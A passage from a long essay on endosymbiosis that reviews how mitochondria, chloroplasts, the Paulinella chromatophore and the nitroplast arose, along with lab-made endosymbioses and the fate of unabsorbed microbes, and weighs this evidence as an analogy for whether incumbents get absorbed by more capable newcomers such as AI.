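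At least one animal has also lost part of its mitochondrial machinery. *Henneguya salminicola*, a tiny relative of jellyfish, forms cysts in the muscles of Pacific salmon. In 2020 Dayana Yahalomi and colleagues reported that it has no mitochondrial genome and has lost the genes for respiring with oxygen, although it still has organelles that look like mitochondria. They did not establish how it gets its energy instead, but it may use fermentation or take energy from the fish. *Apoptotic gene loss in Cnidaria is associated with transition to parasitism* reports that the group to which *Henneguya* belongs has also lost many of the genes for the process by which mitochondria can trigger the death of an animal's cells. The ability to trigger cell death may therefore not protect mitochondria from removal.

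*Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animal intestines, has lost its mitochondria entirely. When Anna Karnkowska and colleagues searched its genome in 2016, they found none of the typical mitochondrial proteins. It makes ATP in its cytosol. Karnkowska and Hampl (2016) explain in *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* that the SUF system, a bacterial set of proteins, now makes its iron-sulphur clusters.

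*Paratrimastix pyriformis*, a close relative of *Monocercomonoides*, has both the SUF system and a reduced mitochondrion. *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* therefore concludes that the SUF genes probably arrived from bacteria before the organelle disappeared. In *Paratrimastix*, the organelle's only remaining essential job seems to be one step in processing the amino acid glycine. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* concludes that losing that step was probably the last stage before losing the organelle. The organelle disappeared at least 100 million years ago, and the oxymonads, the group that includes *Monocercomonoides*, have since evolved many shapes and specialised structures, so its loss is unlikely to have been a brief accident on the way to extinction.

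### Did both partners gain?

In their 2017 paper "Endosymbiosis: The feeling is not mutual", Keeling and the biologist John McCutcheon disputed the idea that the long survival of many endosymbionts means they gain as much as their hosts. They argued that the relationship is often better understood as a host using a captive, and that its benefits and harms depend on whether one considers the host or the endosymbiont.

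The best direct test uses partners that can still live apart. *Paramecium bursaria* is a single-celled predator that keeps *Chlorella* algae inside it. The algae supply it with sugar and oxygen in exchange for nitrogen. For *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis* (2016), Lowe, Minter and colleagues grew both organisms together and apart at several light levels. In the dark, the algae were a burden to the host. In bright light with little food, hosts with algae grew five times as fast as hosts without them.

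Algae grown alone became more numerous as the light got brighter, but the number living inside hosts peaked in dim light and was lowest in the brightest light. Algae inside hosts also photosynthesised less efficiently, probably because the host restricted their nitrogen. Lowe and colleagues found no conditions in which both host and algae gained. But their experiments did not include the predators and parasites that algae face in a pond, so algae that do worse inside a host than in a flask might still do better in the host than in the wild.

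Other biologists think that mutual benefit is common. *Bodo saltans (Kinetoplastida) is dependent on a novel Paracaedibacter-like endosymbiont* calls it perhaps the most common outcome, and gives *Buchnera* and the bacteria of *Euplotes* as examples. They reason that a symbiont passed from parent to offspring reproduces only if its host does, so helping the host helps the symbiont. Hoffmann and Cooper (2024), in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, agree that newly acquired symbionts tend to be parasites but think this kind of inheritance moves them towards mutual benefit.

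The two sides disagree partly because they use different baselines. A *Buchnera* cell is better off in a healthy aphid than in a sick one because it cannot live anywhere else, but that does not show that its lineage is better off than if its ancestor had stayed free. The disagreement over *Euplotes* is also about timescale. The bacteria may multiply with their host for many generations, but Boscaro and colleagues count the arrangement as a loss because each lineage eventually decays and dies out.

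A mathematical model in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* (Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova, 2026) casts doubt on the reasoning about inheritance. Each symbiont has a trait *s* that measures how much it helps its host. The trait multiplies the host's fitness by e<sup>α*s*</sup> and the symbiont's own by e<sup>−β*s*</sup>, where α and β set the strength of each effect. Competition among symbionts inside a cell therefore favours selfish ones, while competition among hosts favours those with helpful symbionts.

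The outcome depends on how effective each kind of selection is. In the simplest case, the trait does not affect the host, and selection among symbionts works as it would in a population of *K*, the number of symbionts per cell. If symbionts also move between hosts, the population size becomes 2*Nm* + *K*, where *N* is the number of hosts and *m* is the chance that a host receives an outside symbiont in each generation. With 100 symbionts per cell and 100,000 hosts, raising *m* from 0 to 1 increases the population size from 100 to 200,100. A selfish mutation with a 0.01 per cent advantage would usually spread or disappear by chance in the smaller population, but selection would make it nearly universal in the larger one.

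When the trait does affect the host, symbionts that pass only from parent to offspring can evolve to cooperate only if the host population is large enough. Under many other conditions the symbiont exploits the host. The host also evolves to take more from the symbiont, and often ends up no better off than before.

Lowe and colleagues observed the reverse, with the host having the upper hand. The difference is probably due to the host's control over its symbionts. In the basic model, the number of symbionts per cell is fixed and the host cannot influence which of them win, but *Paramecium* regulates the number of its algae, and a modern cell controls the division of its mitochondria. The model also assumes a stable environment and leaves out the benefit of reaching a new one, such as the sap diet that aphids could not live on without their symbionts.

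More experiments like the one with *Paramecium* could narrow the dispute, especially if they included predators and viruses. For partners that can no longer live apart, researchers could measure how often symbionts move between hosts, how many each host has, and how a symbiont's mutations affect its own reproduction and the host's. They could also create new partnerships in the laboratory and follow them from the start. These studies would not show how the original partnership helped or harmed the mitochondrion, because its free-living ancestor and first host no longer exist.

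### How long partners have lasted

| Absorbed partner | Host | Approximate age of the partnership | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrion | Eukaryotes | 2 billion years | Reduced in many low-oxygen species, lost in oxymonads |
| *Sulcia* | Cicadas, leafhoppers and relatives | 260–300 million years | Kept in most lineages, with changing partners |
| *Buchnera* | Aphids | 150 million years | Kept in almost all species, sometimes beside a second bacterium |
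| *Tremblaya* | Mealybugs | 100–200 million years | Kept in many species while the bacteria inside it changed |
| *Nardonella* | Weevils | 125 million years | Replaced in several lineages |
| Essential bacteria of *Euplotes* | *Euplotes* | Much younger than the host's dependence | Replaced repeatedly |

*Parallel evolution of Bacteroidota as long-term endosymbionts of insects* gives the age for *Sulcia*, and *Heritability of symbiont density reveals distinct regulatory mechanisms in a tripartite symbiosis* (Parkinson, Gobin and Hughes, 2016) gives the age for *Tremblaya*. These ages make absorption look safer than it was, because they mostly describe partners that survived. A replaced bacterium may leave no trace, and nobody knows how many *Euplotes* has replaced.

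The evidence gives the merger model limited support. An absorbed partner can last for hundreds of millions of years, and insects replaced their partners much less often than they formed new species. But neither age nor usefulness guaranteed a partner's place. Hosts replaced partners when the old one had decayed and another bacterium could enter the body and do the same work. They dropped partners when they acquired genes to do the work themselves, or when a change of diet or surroundings removed the need, as may have happened in some leafhoppers that stopped feeding on sap. Mitochondria have lasted longest, and most eukaryotes still have no other way to get everything that mitochondria provide, though the oxymonads do.

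## How often has a merger of this kind happened?

Bacteria have settled inside other cells many times, but very few have become organelles. *Living together* (Karnkowska, García-Cunchillos and Sałek, 2026) counts four: the mitochondrion, the chloroplast, a photosynthetic body in the amoeba *Paulinella*, and a nitrogen-fixing body in the marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*. Four in about two billion years seems few for the merger model, which requires mergers to be common, though the count depends on what biologists classify as an organelle. Judging how common mergers are also requires knowing how many other encounters between cells ended differently.

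### The chloroplast and its spread

Plastids are chloroplasts and the related bodies in other algae. The first plastid began when a eukaryotic cell, which already had mitochondria, took in a cyanobacterium. Karnkowska and colleagues date this to more than 1.5 billion years ago and think it probably happened in fresh water or on land. The host's descendants are the land plants and the red, green and glaucophyte algae, which together number between 450,000 and 500,000 species.

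The cyanobacterium's genome then shrank much as that of the mitochondrion's ancestor did. In *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles*, Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues (2024) report that no plastid genome now codes for more than 240 proteins. The host makes the rest and sends them in through channels that evolved separately from the mitochondrion's. One of the plastid's main outer channel proteins is a remodelled bacterial protein, unlike the mitochondrion's outer channel. Bacteria have no system for importing proteins, so one had to evolve afresh each time.

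Photosynthesis later spread through a different kind of merger, called secondary endosymbiosis, in which one eukaryote swallowed another and kept it. Several groups of single-celled organisms took in red or green algae this way. The alga usually lost its nucleus, mitochondria and internal skeleton, leaving its plastid wrapped in one or two extra membranes. Cryptomonads, a group of single-celled algae, still keep a tiny remnant of the swallowed alga's nucleus between those membranes. Diatoms, euglenids and most photosynthetic dinoflagellates also got their plastids from swallowed algae. Some dinoflagellates took in algae that had themselves acquired plastids in this way.

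These captures are harder to count than the original one. Euglenids and another group, the chlorarachniophytes, took in different green algae, so they account for at least two events. Biologists still dispute how many times a host took in a red alga, because plastids may have passed between groups. They therefore have no agreed total for mergers once swallowed algae are included, though it is certainly higher than four. In these mergers, a complex cell rather than a bacterium became a single part of another cell.

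Other hosts stop well short of a merger. Some dinoflagellates and euglenids eat algae, digest most of the cell and keep the plastids working for a while, then have to replace them by eating more algae.

### A second origin of photosynthesis in *Paulinella*

*Paulinella* is an amoeba only distantly related to plants. Its photosynthetic species contain two blue-green bodies called chromatophores, which descend from a different group of cyanobacteria than plastids do. *Paulinella* captured their ancestor 90 to 140 million years ago, so biologists can study an organelle at a much earlier stage than the chloroplast. Different strains carry somewhat different chromatophores, but *A single origin of the photosynthetic organelle in different Paulinella lineages* traces them to one capture, so they count as one merger.

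The chromatophore has lost about two-thirds of its ancestor's genes, but its genome is still about a million DNA letters long. *Amoeba Genome Reveals Dominant Host Contribution to Plastid Endosymbiosis* gives a range of 100,000 to 200,000 letters for the plastids of algae and plants. The chromatophore has also grown to about 140 times the volume of its free-living relatives, and it fills much of the amoeba. The amoeba and chromatophore divide in step, and each daughter cell receives one chromatophore.

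Protein import is the usual test for an organelle, and Sørensen and colleagues use it to distinguish two levels of integration. In metabolic integration, the host and endosymbiont exchange small molecules, and the endosymbiont should in theory be able to live outside the host if given the right nutrients. In genetic integration, the endosymbiont has lost essential genes, and the host makes the replacement proteins from nuclear genes and sends them in.

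The chromatophore meets the stricter standard. When researchers isolated chromatophores and identified their proteins, they found hundreds encoded in the amoeba's nucleus. Only about 60 nuclear genes came from the chromatophore. About 170 more came from other bacteria, and most of the imported proteins derive from the host's own genes. The imported proteins include an enzyme that joins strands of DNA, without which the chromatophore could not copy its genome. The longer proteins carry a tag that directs them to the chromatophore, and they pass through the Golgi apparatus, the part of the cell that sorts and packages proteins, to get there. Mitochondria and plastids receive their proteins by quite different routes.

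*Paulinella* therefore shows that a eukaryote could acquire photosynthesis from a bacterium a second time, even when algae were already widespread. But this second acquisition has not been as successful as the first, which produced the chloroplast. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species, and Karnkowska and colleagues see no sign of a large expansion so far.

### The nitroplast

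All organisms need nitrogen, but only some bacteria and archaea can convert nitrogen gas from the air into a form that cells can use. Biologists first detected one of these microbes, the marine cyanobacterium UCYN-A, from its genes in seawater, and later found that it lives inside *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*. For years they regarded it as an endosymbiont.

In *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga* (2024), Coale and colleagues argued that a bacterium living inside an alga had become an organelle at an early stage of evolution, which they named the nitroplast. According to the Advanced Light Source, the X-ray laboratory where they imaged the algae, they relied on two criteria: the nitroplast needs proteins from its host, and it divides in close coordination with the host cell. The team found more than 350 proteins in the nitroplast that the alga's nucleus encodes. About 62 per cent of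 these proteins end in a similar stretch of amino acids, which appears to be an address tag that the cell removes on entry. One imported enzyme helps start protein production, and the nitroplast has lost its own gene for it. The biologist Oliver Caspari, who was not involved, told Buehler of Science News that protein import was "really the smoking gun". Each alga has a single nitroplast, which it copies and passes on when it divides.

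Some biologists are more cautious. *Evolution of molecular communication in the permanent Azolla symbiosis* calls the nitroplast "organelle-like" and notes that nobody has found any genes that moved from it to the alga's nucleus. The alga can also lose its nitroplast in the laboratory when given nitrogen compounds. Neither point seems decisive. Protein import gives a host control over its partner whether or not the genes came from that partner, and biologists still class mitochondria as organelles even though oxymonads have lost theirs. But the alga's ability to live without its nitroplast suggests that the nitroplast, which needs hundreds of the alga's proteins, still depends on the alga more than the alga depends on it. The preprint *Diel remodeling and cellular integration of the nitroplast* notes that biologists still do not understand how the alga fits the nitroplast into its cell and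 regulates it.

Whether a group of diatoms that includes *Epithemia* adds to the count depends on the definition. Between 12 and 35 million years ago, their ancestor took in a nitrogen-fixing cyanobacterium related to the nitroplast's ancestor. The diatoms pass its descendants to their offspring in both sexual and asexual reproduction, but a search in one species found only six host proteins concentrated in these endosymbionts. Elhai (2026), in *Genomes of N2-fixing endosymbionts of unicellular eukaryotes and host-independence*, compared six of the endosymbionts' genomes. The endosymbionts had lost photosynthesis but kept the machinery for copying DNA and making proteins, and some seemed to need little from the host except a source of carbon.

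*Genomes of nitrogen-fixing eukaryotes reveal an alternate path for organellogenesis* (2025) nevertheless describes them as permanent compartments of the diatom cell, and challenges the view that an organelle must import proteins or have transferred genes to the nucleus. If permanence and inheritance were enough, the count would also include these diatoms and many insect endosymbionts. Some insects even send a few proteins into their bacteria, and Sørensen and colleagues expect further research to blur the boundary between endosymbionts and organelles more.

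If we count only mergers in which the host had no mitochondria beforehand, the count falls to one, the origin of the mitochondrion itself. The hosts of the chloroplast, the chromatophore and the nitroplast were eukaryotes that already had mitochondria, internal membranes and systems for moving proteins around. On the view that the mitochondrion was acquired early in the evolution of eukaryotes, its host also had hardly any internal membranes or systems for moving proteins.

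### Starting mergers in the laboratory

If a lasting endosymbiosis is easy to start, researchers should be able to create one. Kwang Jeon's amoebae remain the most striking case, although he did not plan the infection. They came to need the bacteria that had infected them, but did not become more capable. In 1972 Jeon reported testing this dependence by moving nuclei between cells. When he put the nucleus of an infected amoeba into the body of an uninfected one, the new cell could live only if live bacteria were also present. The bacteria could still live in other strains of amoeba, so they depended less on this host than it did on them.

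Mehta, Supekova and colleagues (2018), in *Engineering yeast endosymbionts as a step toward the evolution of mitochondria*, set out to build a partnership between a bacterium and a yeast. They gave the bacterium, *E. coli*, a transporter from another bacterium that lives inside amoebae, which let it release ATP. They also removed a gene it needed to make vitamin B1, so that it would depend on its host. The host was a baker's yeast that could not grow on glycerol because it could not respire. If the bacteria supplied enough ATP, the yeast would grow on glycerol.

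In the first attempts, the team softened the yeast's cell wall and fused the two kinds of cell with a chemical, but yeast without any mitochondrial DNA produced no colonies. When they used a strain with a milder mitochondrial defect, colonies grew, but most were *E. coli* living outside the yeast. The partnership became reliable only when the bacteria also carried genes from *Chlamydia*, a parasite that lives inside animal cells. The proteins from these genes probably stop the host from digesting the bacteria. With three such genes, the yeast and its bacteria lasted for more than 40 doublings on glycerol. When the team returned the yeast to a rich medium with glucose, free *E. coli* appeared alongside it, so the bacteria could still live outside the host.

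Later experiments replaced *E. coli* with photosynthetic cyanobacteria. *Engineering artificial photosynthetic life-forms through endosymbiosis* reports that the cyanobacteria could briefly support the defective yeast even without an added ATP transporter. *Introducing carbon assimilation in yeasts using photosynthetic directed endosymbiosis* describes an attempt to make the cyanobacteria supply carbon compounds as well as ATP. All these yeasts depended on their bacteria because the researchers had disabled the yeast and chosen the conditions.

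In *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*, Giger, Ernst and colleagues (2024) put bacteria into a strain of the fungus *Rhizopus microsporus* that normally lives without them. Other strains naturally carry the bacterium *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica*, which makes a toxin that protects them. Those strains cannot form spores without the bacterium. The team sharpened a hollow needle with an opening less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide and used pressure to push between 1 and 30 bacteria into a young fungus.

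*E. coli* multiplied quickly inside the fungus, which responded by building internal walls around the crowded areas. The team injected it six times and found no bacteria in the spores they checked. In a strain that does not normally carry it, *M. rhizoxinica* spread through the fungus without triggering the walls and entered a few of the spores. At first, only 6.3 per cent of the spores with bacteria grew, compared with 63 per cent of those without.

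Giger and colleagues then used a sorting machine to pick out the spores with bacteria, grew a new generation from them and repeated the process for ten rounds. By the end, 75 per cent of the spores with bacteria grew, and the share of spores carrying bacteria had risen from 0.01 per cent to as much as 24.1 per cent. The fungus also made the bacterium's toxin, which this strain had never done. The team detected mutations only in the fungus, so the host did most of the adapting.

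The partnership still needed the sorting machine. When the team stopped selecting, the original pairing fell below 1 in 100,000 spores within one round, while the evolved pairing took four or five. In nature, the toxin might have provided the selection by protecting the fungus from predators, but the team did not test this.

In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Induced endosymbiosis between a fungus and bacterium reveals a shift from antagonism*, Gassler, Giger and colleagues (2025) injected the fungus with *Ralstonia pickettii*, a free-living bacterium that could not enter by itself. The fungus switched on genes for defence and for rebuilding its cell wall. The team followed three injections for five rounds of selection and continued one of them to 20. Over time, the defence genes became less active and the spores tolerated more bacteria.

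Gassler and colleagues describe this as a shift from conflict to commensalism, in which the host neither gains nor loses. That seems generous, because even late in the experiment, fungi with bacteria grew more slowly than those without. When the team stored spores from the twentieth round without food, the share of colonised spores that could still grow fell from 42 per cent to less than 1 per cent in 28 days. For spores without bacteria, it fell from 67 to 32 per cent.

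These experiments make it less surprising that some bacteria survive and persist inside other cells. But the researchers got the bacteria past the cell wall and, in most cases, removed every host that had lost them. The experiments also lasted for tens of generations, whereas the organelles took millions of years to form. The experiments therefore help explain how bacteria get past the first obstacles, but provide little evidence about the odds of getting past the later ones.

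### Why did the mitochondrion arise only once?

All mitochondria trace back to a single merger, which could mean that such mergers are extremely improbable. That would fit a larger argument about life in the universe, made by the physicist Brandon Carter in 1983. Human beings took nearly five billion years to appear on Earth, about half the ten billion years for which the Sun will burn steadily. Carter saw no reason why evolution should normally take about as long as a star burns. If intelligent life usually evolved quickly, people should have found themselves on a much younger planet. He concluded that intelligent life usually takes far longer than a star's lifetime to evolve, and that people exist because evolution on Earth got through one or two very unlikely "hard steps".

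The origin of the eukaryotic cell, or some part of it, appears on six of the eight published lists of proposed hard steps compared in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025). Mills and colleagues argue that one common test for a hard step, whether it happened only once, is weak because a probable event can also look unique.

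A merger of this kind can look unique if the descendants of other such mergers have died out. In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij compared innovations that seem to have evolved once with others that evolved repeatedly. The apparent one-offs were more often over 540 million years old, which left more time for evidence of other cases to disappear. He also looked at groups that had recently and independently evolved the same feature. Of those with a fossil record, 50 to 75 per cent had five species or fewer, and small groups die out easily. Mills and colleagues point out that if the three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise them as a second origin of photosynthesis in eukaryotes. Some puzzling fossils of early complex cells might likewise come from other mergers between bacteria and archaea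 that left no living descendants.

That explanation is possible but difficult to test, because a lineage that left no trace looks the same as one that never existed. The single-celled fossils do not preserve the genes that could show whether the organisms had an independent origin.

One success can also prevent later ones, which biologists call incumbency or a priority effect. Once a group is good at a way of life, newcomers struggle to compete. Mills and colleagues give the example of bacteria that live on light, which evolved two different systems for capturing it. One uses light more efficiently and the other uses the cell's protein more efficiently, so neither could displace the other, but together they may have prevented a third from evolving. In the same way, a cell that had just acquired a respiring bacterium would have had to compete with eukaryotes whose mitochondria had been improving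 for hundreds of millions of years.

*Paulinella* is awkward for a strict version of this view, since its ancestor gained photosynthesis long after algae had spread across the world. The incumbents may have made such mergers rare without preventing them. A ciliate, a kind of single-celled predator, offers better support. It lives without oxygen, where an ordinary mitochondrion cannot respire, and Karnkowska and colleagues include it among their examples because it carries bacteria that use nitrate instead of oxygen. The researchers who discovered these bacteria reported in 2021 that they supply the ciliate with ATP, a role close to the mitochondrion's usual one.

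But the ciliate, like the host of every later organelle, was already a eukaryote. The argument that such a merger is improbable is strongest for the original host, if that host was a simple archaeon that could not engulf other cells. In mealybugs, one bacterium lives inside another, but both are inside the cells of an insect that keeps them alive.

Mills and colleagues add that the right conditions may have arrived late. The last common ancestor of eukaryotes probably respired with oxygen and made steroids, processes that need between 0.001 and 0.4 per cent of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere reached that range between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago. If Kay and colleagues are right that the mitochondrion was probably established by about 2.2 billion years ago, the merger happened soon after it became possible, as we would expect if it was fairly probable rather than extremely improbable.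 However, this argument relies on a single match between two uncertain dates, and the hydrogen hypothesis does not need oxygen for the first steps. Mills and colleagues offer their account as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not as a refutation of it.

Which explanation is right matters for the merger model. If mergers are improbable, the mitochondrion was a fluke. If they are common but most of the resulting lineages die out, absorption is easy but survival is difficult. If incumbents prevent repeats, the number of successes reflects how many openings there were more than how often two parties that meet would merge.

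### Working out the odds

A base rate is the share of past cases in which something happened, so it depends on the failures as well as the successes. Every row of the table counts the same four organelles, but as a share of a different group of cases. Nobody knows the totals in the last two rows, so the figures there are assumptions chosen to show how the choice of group changes the rate.

| Reference class | Cases | Absorptions | Implied chance of absorption |
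|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers that produced a lasting organelle | 4 | 4 | 100 per cent |
| Meetings between a more capable newcomer and an incumbent | 10,000 (assumed) | 4 | 0.04 per cent |
| Encounters between different kinds of microbe | 10<sup>34</sup> (assumed) | 4 | 4 in 10<sup>34</sup> |

The 100 per cent in the first row is true by definition, because a case enters the list only if the partner was absorbed. Anyone who uses the great mergers of evolution to predict an incumbent's likely fate is relying on this figure, perhaps without noticing.

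The figure for encounters is based on William Martin's estimate that about 10<sup>40</sup> prokaryotic cells have ever lived, and on the assumption that one in a million of them came into close contact with a different kind of cell. Even if the true number were trillions of times higher or lower, absorption would still be extremely rare. But this class is unfair to the merger model in another way. With so many encounters, an event can be almost impossible in each one and still be likely to happen somewhere. The mitochondrion shows that at least one encounter led to a merger, but not how likely a merger is when a particular bacterium meets a particular archaeon.

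The middle row is the closest to the comparison with AI and the hardest to fill in. Biologists have no list of every time a more capable organism met an established one. The assumed total of 10,000 could easily be a hundred times too low, which would reduce the chance to 0.0004 per cent. The number of absorptions is uncertain too. On the early view of the mitochondrion's origin, for example, the host was not the more capable partner, so that merger may not belong in the row.

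Cyanobacteria allow a slightly better estimate, because some recent captures have not yet had time to disappear. Elhai counts three cyanobacteria that became organelles in 1.6 billion years: the chloroplast, the chromatophore and the nitroplast. At least four others have moved into diatoms and dinoflagellates in relatively recent times. He suggests that we may be lucky to live just after four rare events, or that such captures are common but usually "come and go".

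If all four happened within the last 35 million years, the upper estimate for *Epithemia* and its relatives, and captures had always happened at that rate, there would have been about 180 earlier ones. We know of three, which would be a survival rate of less than 2 per cent, and two of those are only about 100 million years old, so they may disappear as well. The calculation is rough, because Elhai does not date the other three recent captures and diatoms have existed for only a small part of the 1.6 billion years. If captures used to be ten times rarer, there would have been about 18 earlier ones, and the survival rate would be one in six. In both cases, a count of the organelles we can see today misses most of the captures.

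The fungus experiments produced the same bias on a small scale. Giger and colleagues divided the spores from one successful injection into ten lines, and bacteria remained in the fungus throughout the experiment. But the team discarded the spores without bacteria in every round, and the six injections of *E. coli* left nothing in the spores to study. An observer who saw only the final cultures might wrongly conclude that fungi readily accept bacteria. Natural selection and extinction have removed failed partnerships in much the same way, without leaving a record of how many there were.

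A fair estimate would need a list of encounters chosen without knowing how they ended, including pairs in which one side ate, infected, displaced or ignored the other, as well as those that merged. Giger and colleagues think that bacteria probably enter other cells often in nature and that most of these associations are unstable and short-lived, but biologists have not measured how often this happens. Until they do, the known organelles show that absorption is possible and has happened more than once, but we cannot use them to estimate how likely it is.

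## What happened to the microbes that were not absorbed?

The bacterium that became the mitochondrion came from one lineage among very many. Most of its relatives stayed outside other cells, so their history is a better guide to what usually happened to established microbes once complex cells appeared. Agüera y Arcas drew on that history in his conversation with Bratton when he offered the reassurance that "what was there before is generally still there."

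### The relatives that stayed free

SAR11 is a group of bacteria that drift in seawater and feed on dissolved organic matter. They are the most abundant bacteria in the sea, and they are alphaproteobacteria, as the mitochondrion's ancestor probably was. Hays and Fuchsman (2025), in *SAR11 ecotypes across ocean basins change with depth*, estimated from DNA collected at 30 places in six ocean basins that SAR11 generally made up 30 to 50 per cent of the bacteria and archaea in sunlit water and 10 to 25 per cent in deep water. *Combined Analyses of the ITS Loci and the Corresponding 16S rRNA Genes* gives a world population of about 2.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> cells. Logares (2024), in *Decoding populations in the ocean microbiome*, puts the total number of prokaryotes in the ocean at about 10<sup>29</sup>, which would make SAR11 roughly a quarter of them.

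SAR11 cells are small, with few genes, a large surface for their volume and many transport proteins, so they can live on very dilute food. But they rely on their surroundings for some amino acids and vitamins, and they cannot respond quickly to sudden increases in food. Hays and Fuchsman found that some types of SAR11 were more common where eukaryotic algae grew and others where cyanobacteria did, but the abundance of the whole group did not depend on which of the two dominated. Eukaryotes may therefore have created niches for particular types of SAR11 without making the group more or less successful. On the family tree that Kay and colleagues used, SAR11 is only distantly related to the mitochondrion, so its success does not show how the mitochondrion's closest relatives fared.

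Cyanobacteria, the group that produced the chloroplast, have also done well outside other cells. Ribalet, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Future Ocean Warming May Cause Large Reductions in Prochlorococcus Biomass and Productivity*, call *Prochlorococcus* the most abundant photosynthetic organism on Earth. In parts of the South Pacific it accounts for more than 45 per cent of the bacterial and archaeal genomes in sunlit water, according to *Co-culture and biogeography of Prochlorococcus and SAR11*. *Quantification of the coupled dynamics of marine microbes and reactive oxygen species* reports that *Prochlorococcus* and its relative *Synechococcus* carry out up to about half of the ocean's carbon fixation, the conversion of carbon dioxide into living matter. But *Prochlorococcus* is closer to the ancestor of the chromatophore in *Paulinella* than to the ancestor of the chloroplast. Javaux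 (2025), in *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis*, describes the chloroplast's ancestor as similar to *Gloeomargarita*, a much less conspicuous freshwater cyanobacterium.

### How much of life is still microbial?

Biologists compare groups of organisms that differ greatly in size by estimating how much carbon each group contains. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, combined hundreds of studies into a census of all life by this measure.

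| Group | Estimated biomass (billion tonnes of carbon) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 1.2-fold |
| Bacteria | 70 | 10-fold |
| Fungi | 12 | 3-fold |
| Archaea | 7 | 13-fold |
| Protists (mostly single-celled eukaryotes) | 4 | 4-fold |
| Animals | 2 | 5-fold |
| People (included in animals) | 0.06 | not given |

By these figures, bacteria weigh 35 times as much as animals and more than a thousand times as much as people. A few months later, *The biomass and biodiversity of the continental subsurface* (2018) estimated the number of cells living in continental rock and lowered the combined total for bacteria and archaea to between 23 and 31 billion tonnes, which would still be 12 to 16 times the weight of animals.

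Comparing bacteria only with animals makes bacteria look more dominant than they are, because animals are a tiny part of eukaryotic life. The eukaryotes in the census total about 468 billion tonnes, six times as much as the bacteria and archaea. Much of that is wood, but plant roots and leaves alone come to about 150 billion tonnes, compared with about 9 billion for bacteria outside the deep subsurface. Bacteria still have enormous populations, but most living matter on the sunlit land is now eukaryotic. Nobody knows how much bacteria weighed before eukaryotes existed, so the census cannot show whether they have increased or declined since.

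Animal guts gave microbes new places to live, but most bacteria still live in places that existed long before guts did. A human body contains roughly 40 trillion bacteria, so the world's eight billion people carry about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Other animals together carry many more, but the ocean has about 300,000 times as many prokaryotes as all people combined.

### The lineages that vanished

The organisms between the archaea and modern eukaryotes did much worse. By Kay and colleagues' dates, the host's lineage split from its closest known archaeal relatives 1 to 1.4 billion years before the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes. The lineage must have branched many times in that interval, but none of these side branches, which biologists call stem lineages, has a known living descendant.

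The absence of survivors is partly a matter of definition. If biologists found a living descendant of one of these branches, they would shorten the interval to start where that branch split off. The interval's length is better evidence, because every branch from a billion years of evolution has either died out or escaped notice.

Some of these organisms may have left chemical traces. Almost all eukaryotes build steroids such as cholesterol in a series of steps and use them in their membranes. The biochemist Konrad Bloch suggested that some compounds that are now only intermediates were once the finished product, though he did not think anyone would find them in ancient rock. Jochen Brocks, Benjamin Nettersheim and colleagues have since found these simpler "protosteroids" in dozens of rocks. To know what to look for, they first converted modern steroids into the forms that fossilisation would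 produce, according to *Remains of an extinct world of organisms discovered*, an account from GFZ, a German research centre that took part. *Lost world of complex life and the late rise of the eukaryotic crown* (2023) dates the compounds to between about 1,640 and 800 million years ago and attributes them to organisms widespread in water, probably a mixture of bacteria and stem eukaryotes. Molecules typical of modern eukaryotes became common only at the end of that period.

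The discoverers have offered two accounts of how the older organisms disappeared. In GFZ's version, modern eukaryotes were probably better at surviving heat, cold and ultraviolet light, and they displaced their relatives as oxygen rose and ice later covered much of the planet. In Australian National University's *Scientists discover ‘lost world’ of our earliest ancestors* (2023), Brocks compares the older organisms to the dinosaurs, which had to go extinct before mammals could become large and abundant. This comparison implies that the older organisms died out before modern eukaryotes took their place, rather than being displaced by them. The date of the extinction would help to decide between the two accounts, but it is unknown, according to the university.

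Javaux doubts that the molecules record a separate extinct world. Some living bacteria also make protosteroids. Modern steroids appear in the rocks only from about 800 million years ago, but fossils of multicellular algae are at least a billion years old, so modern eukaryotes existed at least 200 million years before those steroids appear. Javaux suggests that early members of today's groups may still have made the older compounds. If so, some protosteroids came from ancestors of living eukaryotes, not from the extinct stem lineages. This objection weakens the chemical evidence for how common the stem lineages were, but it does not suggest that any of them survive today. Javaux also thinks that some may have lived on beside modern eukaryotes.

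Sandin, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes*, found that any such overlap was probably very long. They built family trees from 75,975 distinct ribosomal DNA sequences, many from organisms never grown in a laboratory, and dated them with 77 fossils. The trees place the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes about 1,775 million years ago, and most of the main groups had appeared by about 1,075 million years ago. New species formed slowly throughout this time. Sandin and colleagues suggest that competition from other lineages, including stem lineages, may have slowed their formation, but family trees of living species cannot show what extinct competitors did.

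They compare this to the way flowering plants took over the tropics from conifers, which are still abundant in cold northern forests. An established group can therefore lose its best territory and survive if it can live somewhere the newcomer does less well. The stem eukaryotes either had no such place or eventually lost it.

### What people did to other mammals

The spread of people is a more recent and better-documented case of a capable newcomer, and Bar-On and colleagues estimated its effects too. Human activity contributed to the extinction of about half of the large land mammal species between 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. The total mass of wild land mammals is now about a seventh of what it was before, and that of wild marine mammals about a fifth. Plant mass has fallen by about half as people cleared vegetation for farms and fuel. Bar-On and colleagues call their figures for vertebrates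 before human influence a crude first step, but losses this large would probably still be substantial after considerable correction.

Some mammals became part of the human economy instead. Livestock now weigh about 14 times as much as all wild mammals, so by weight, most mammals other than people have been absorbed. But people have domesticated only a few dozen of the several thousand mammal species. A wild species that stood in the way of farming was far more likely to decline or go extinct than to be domesticated.

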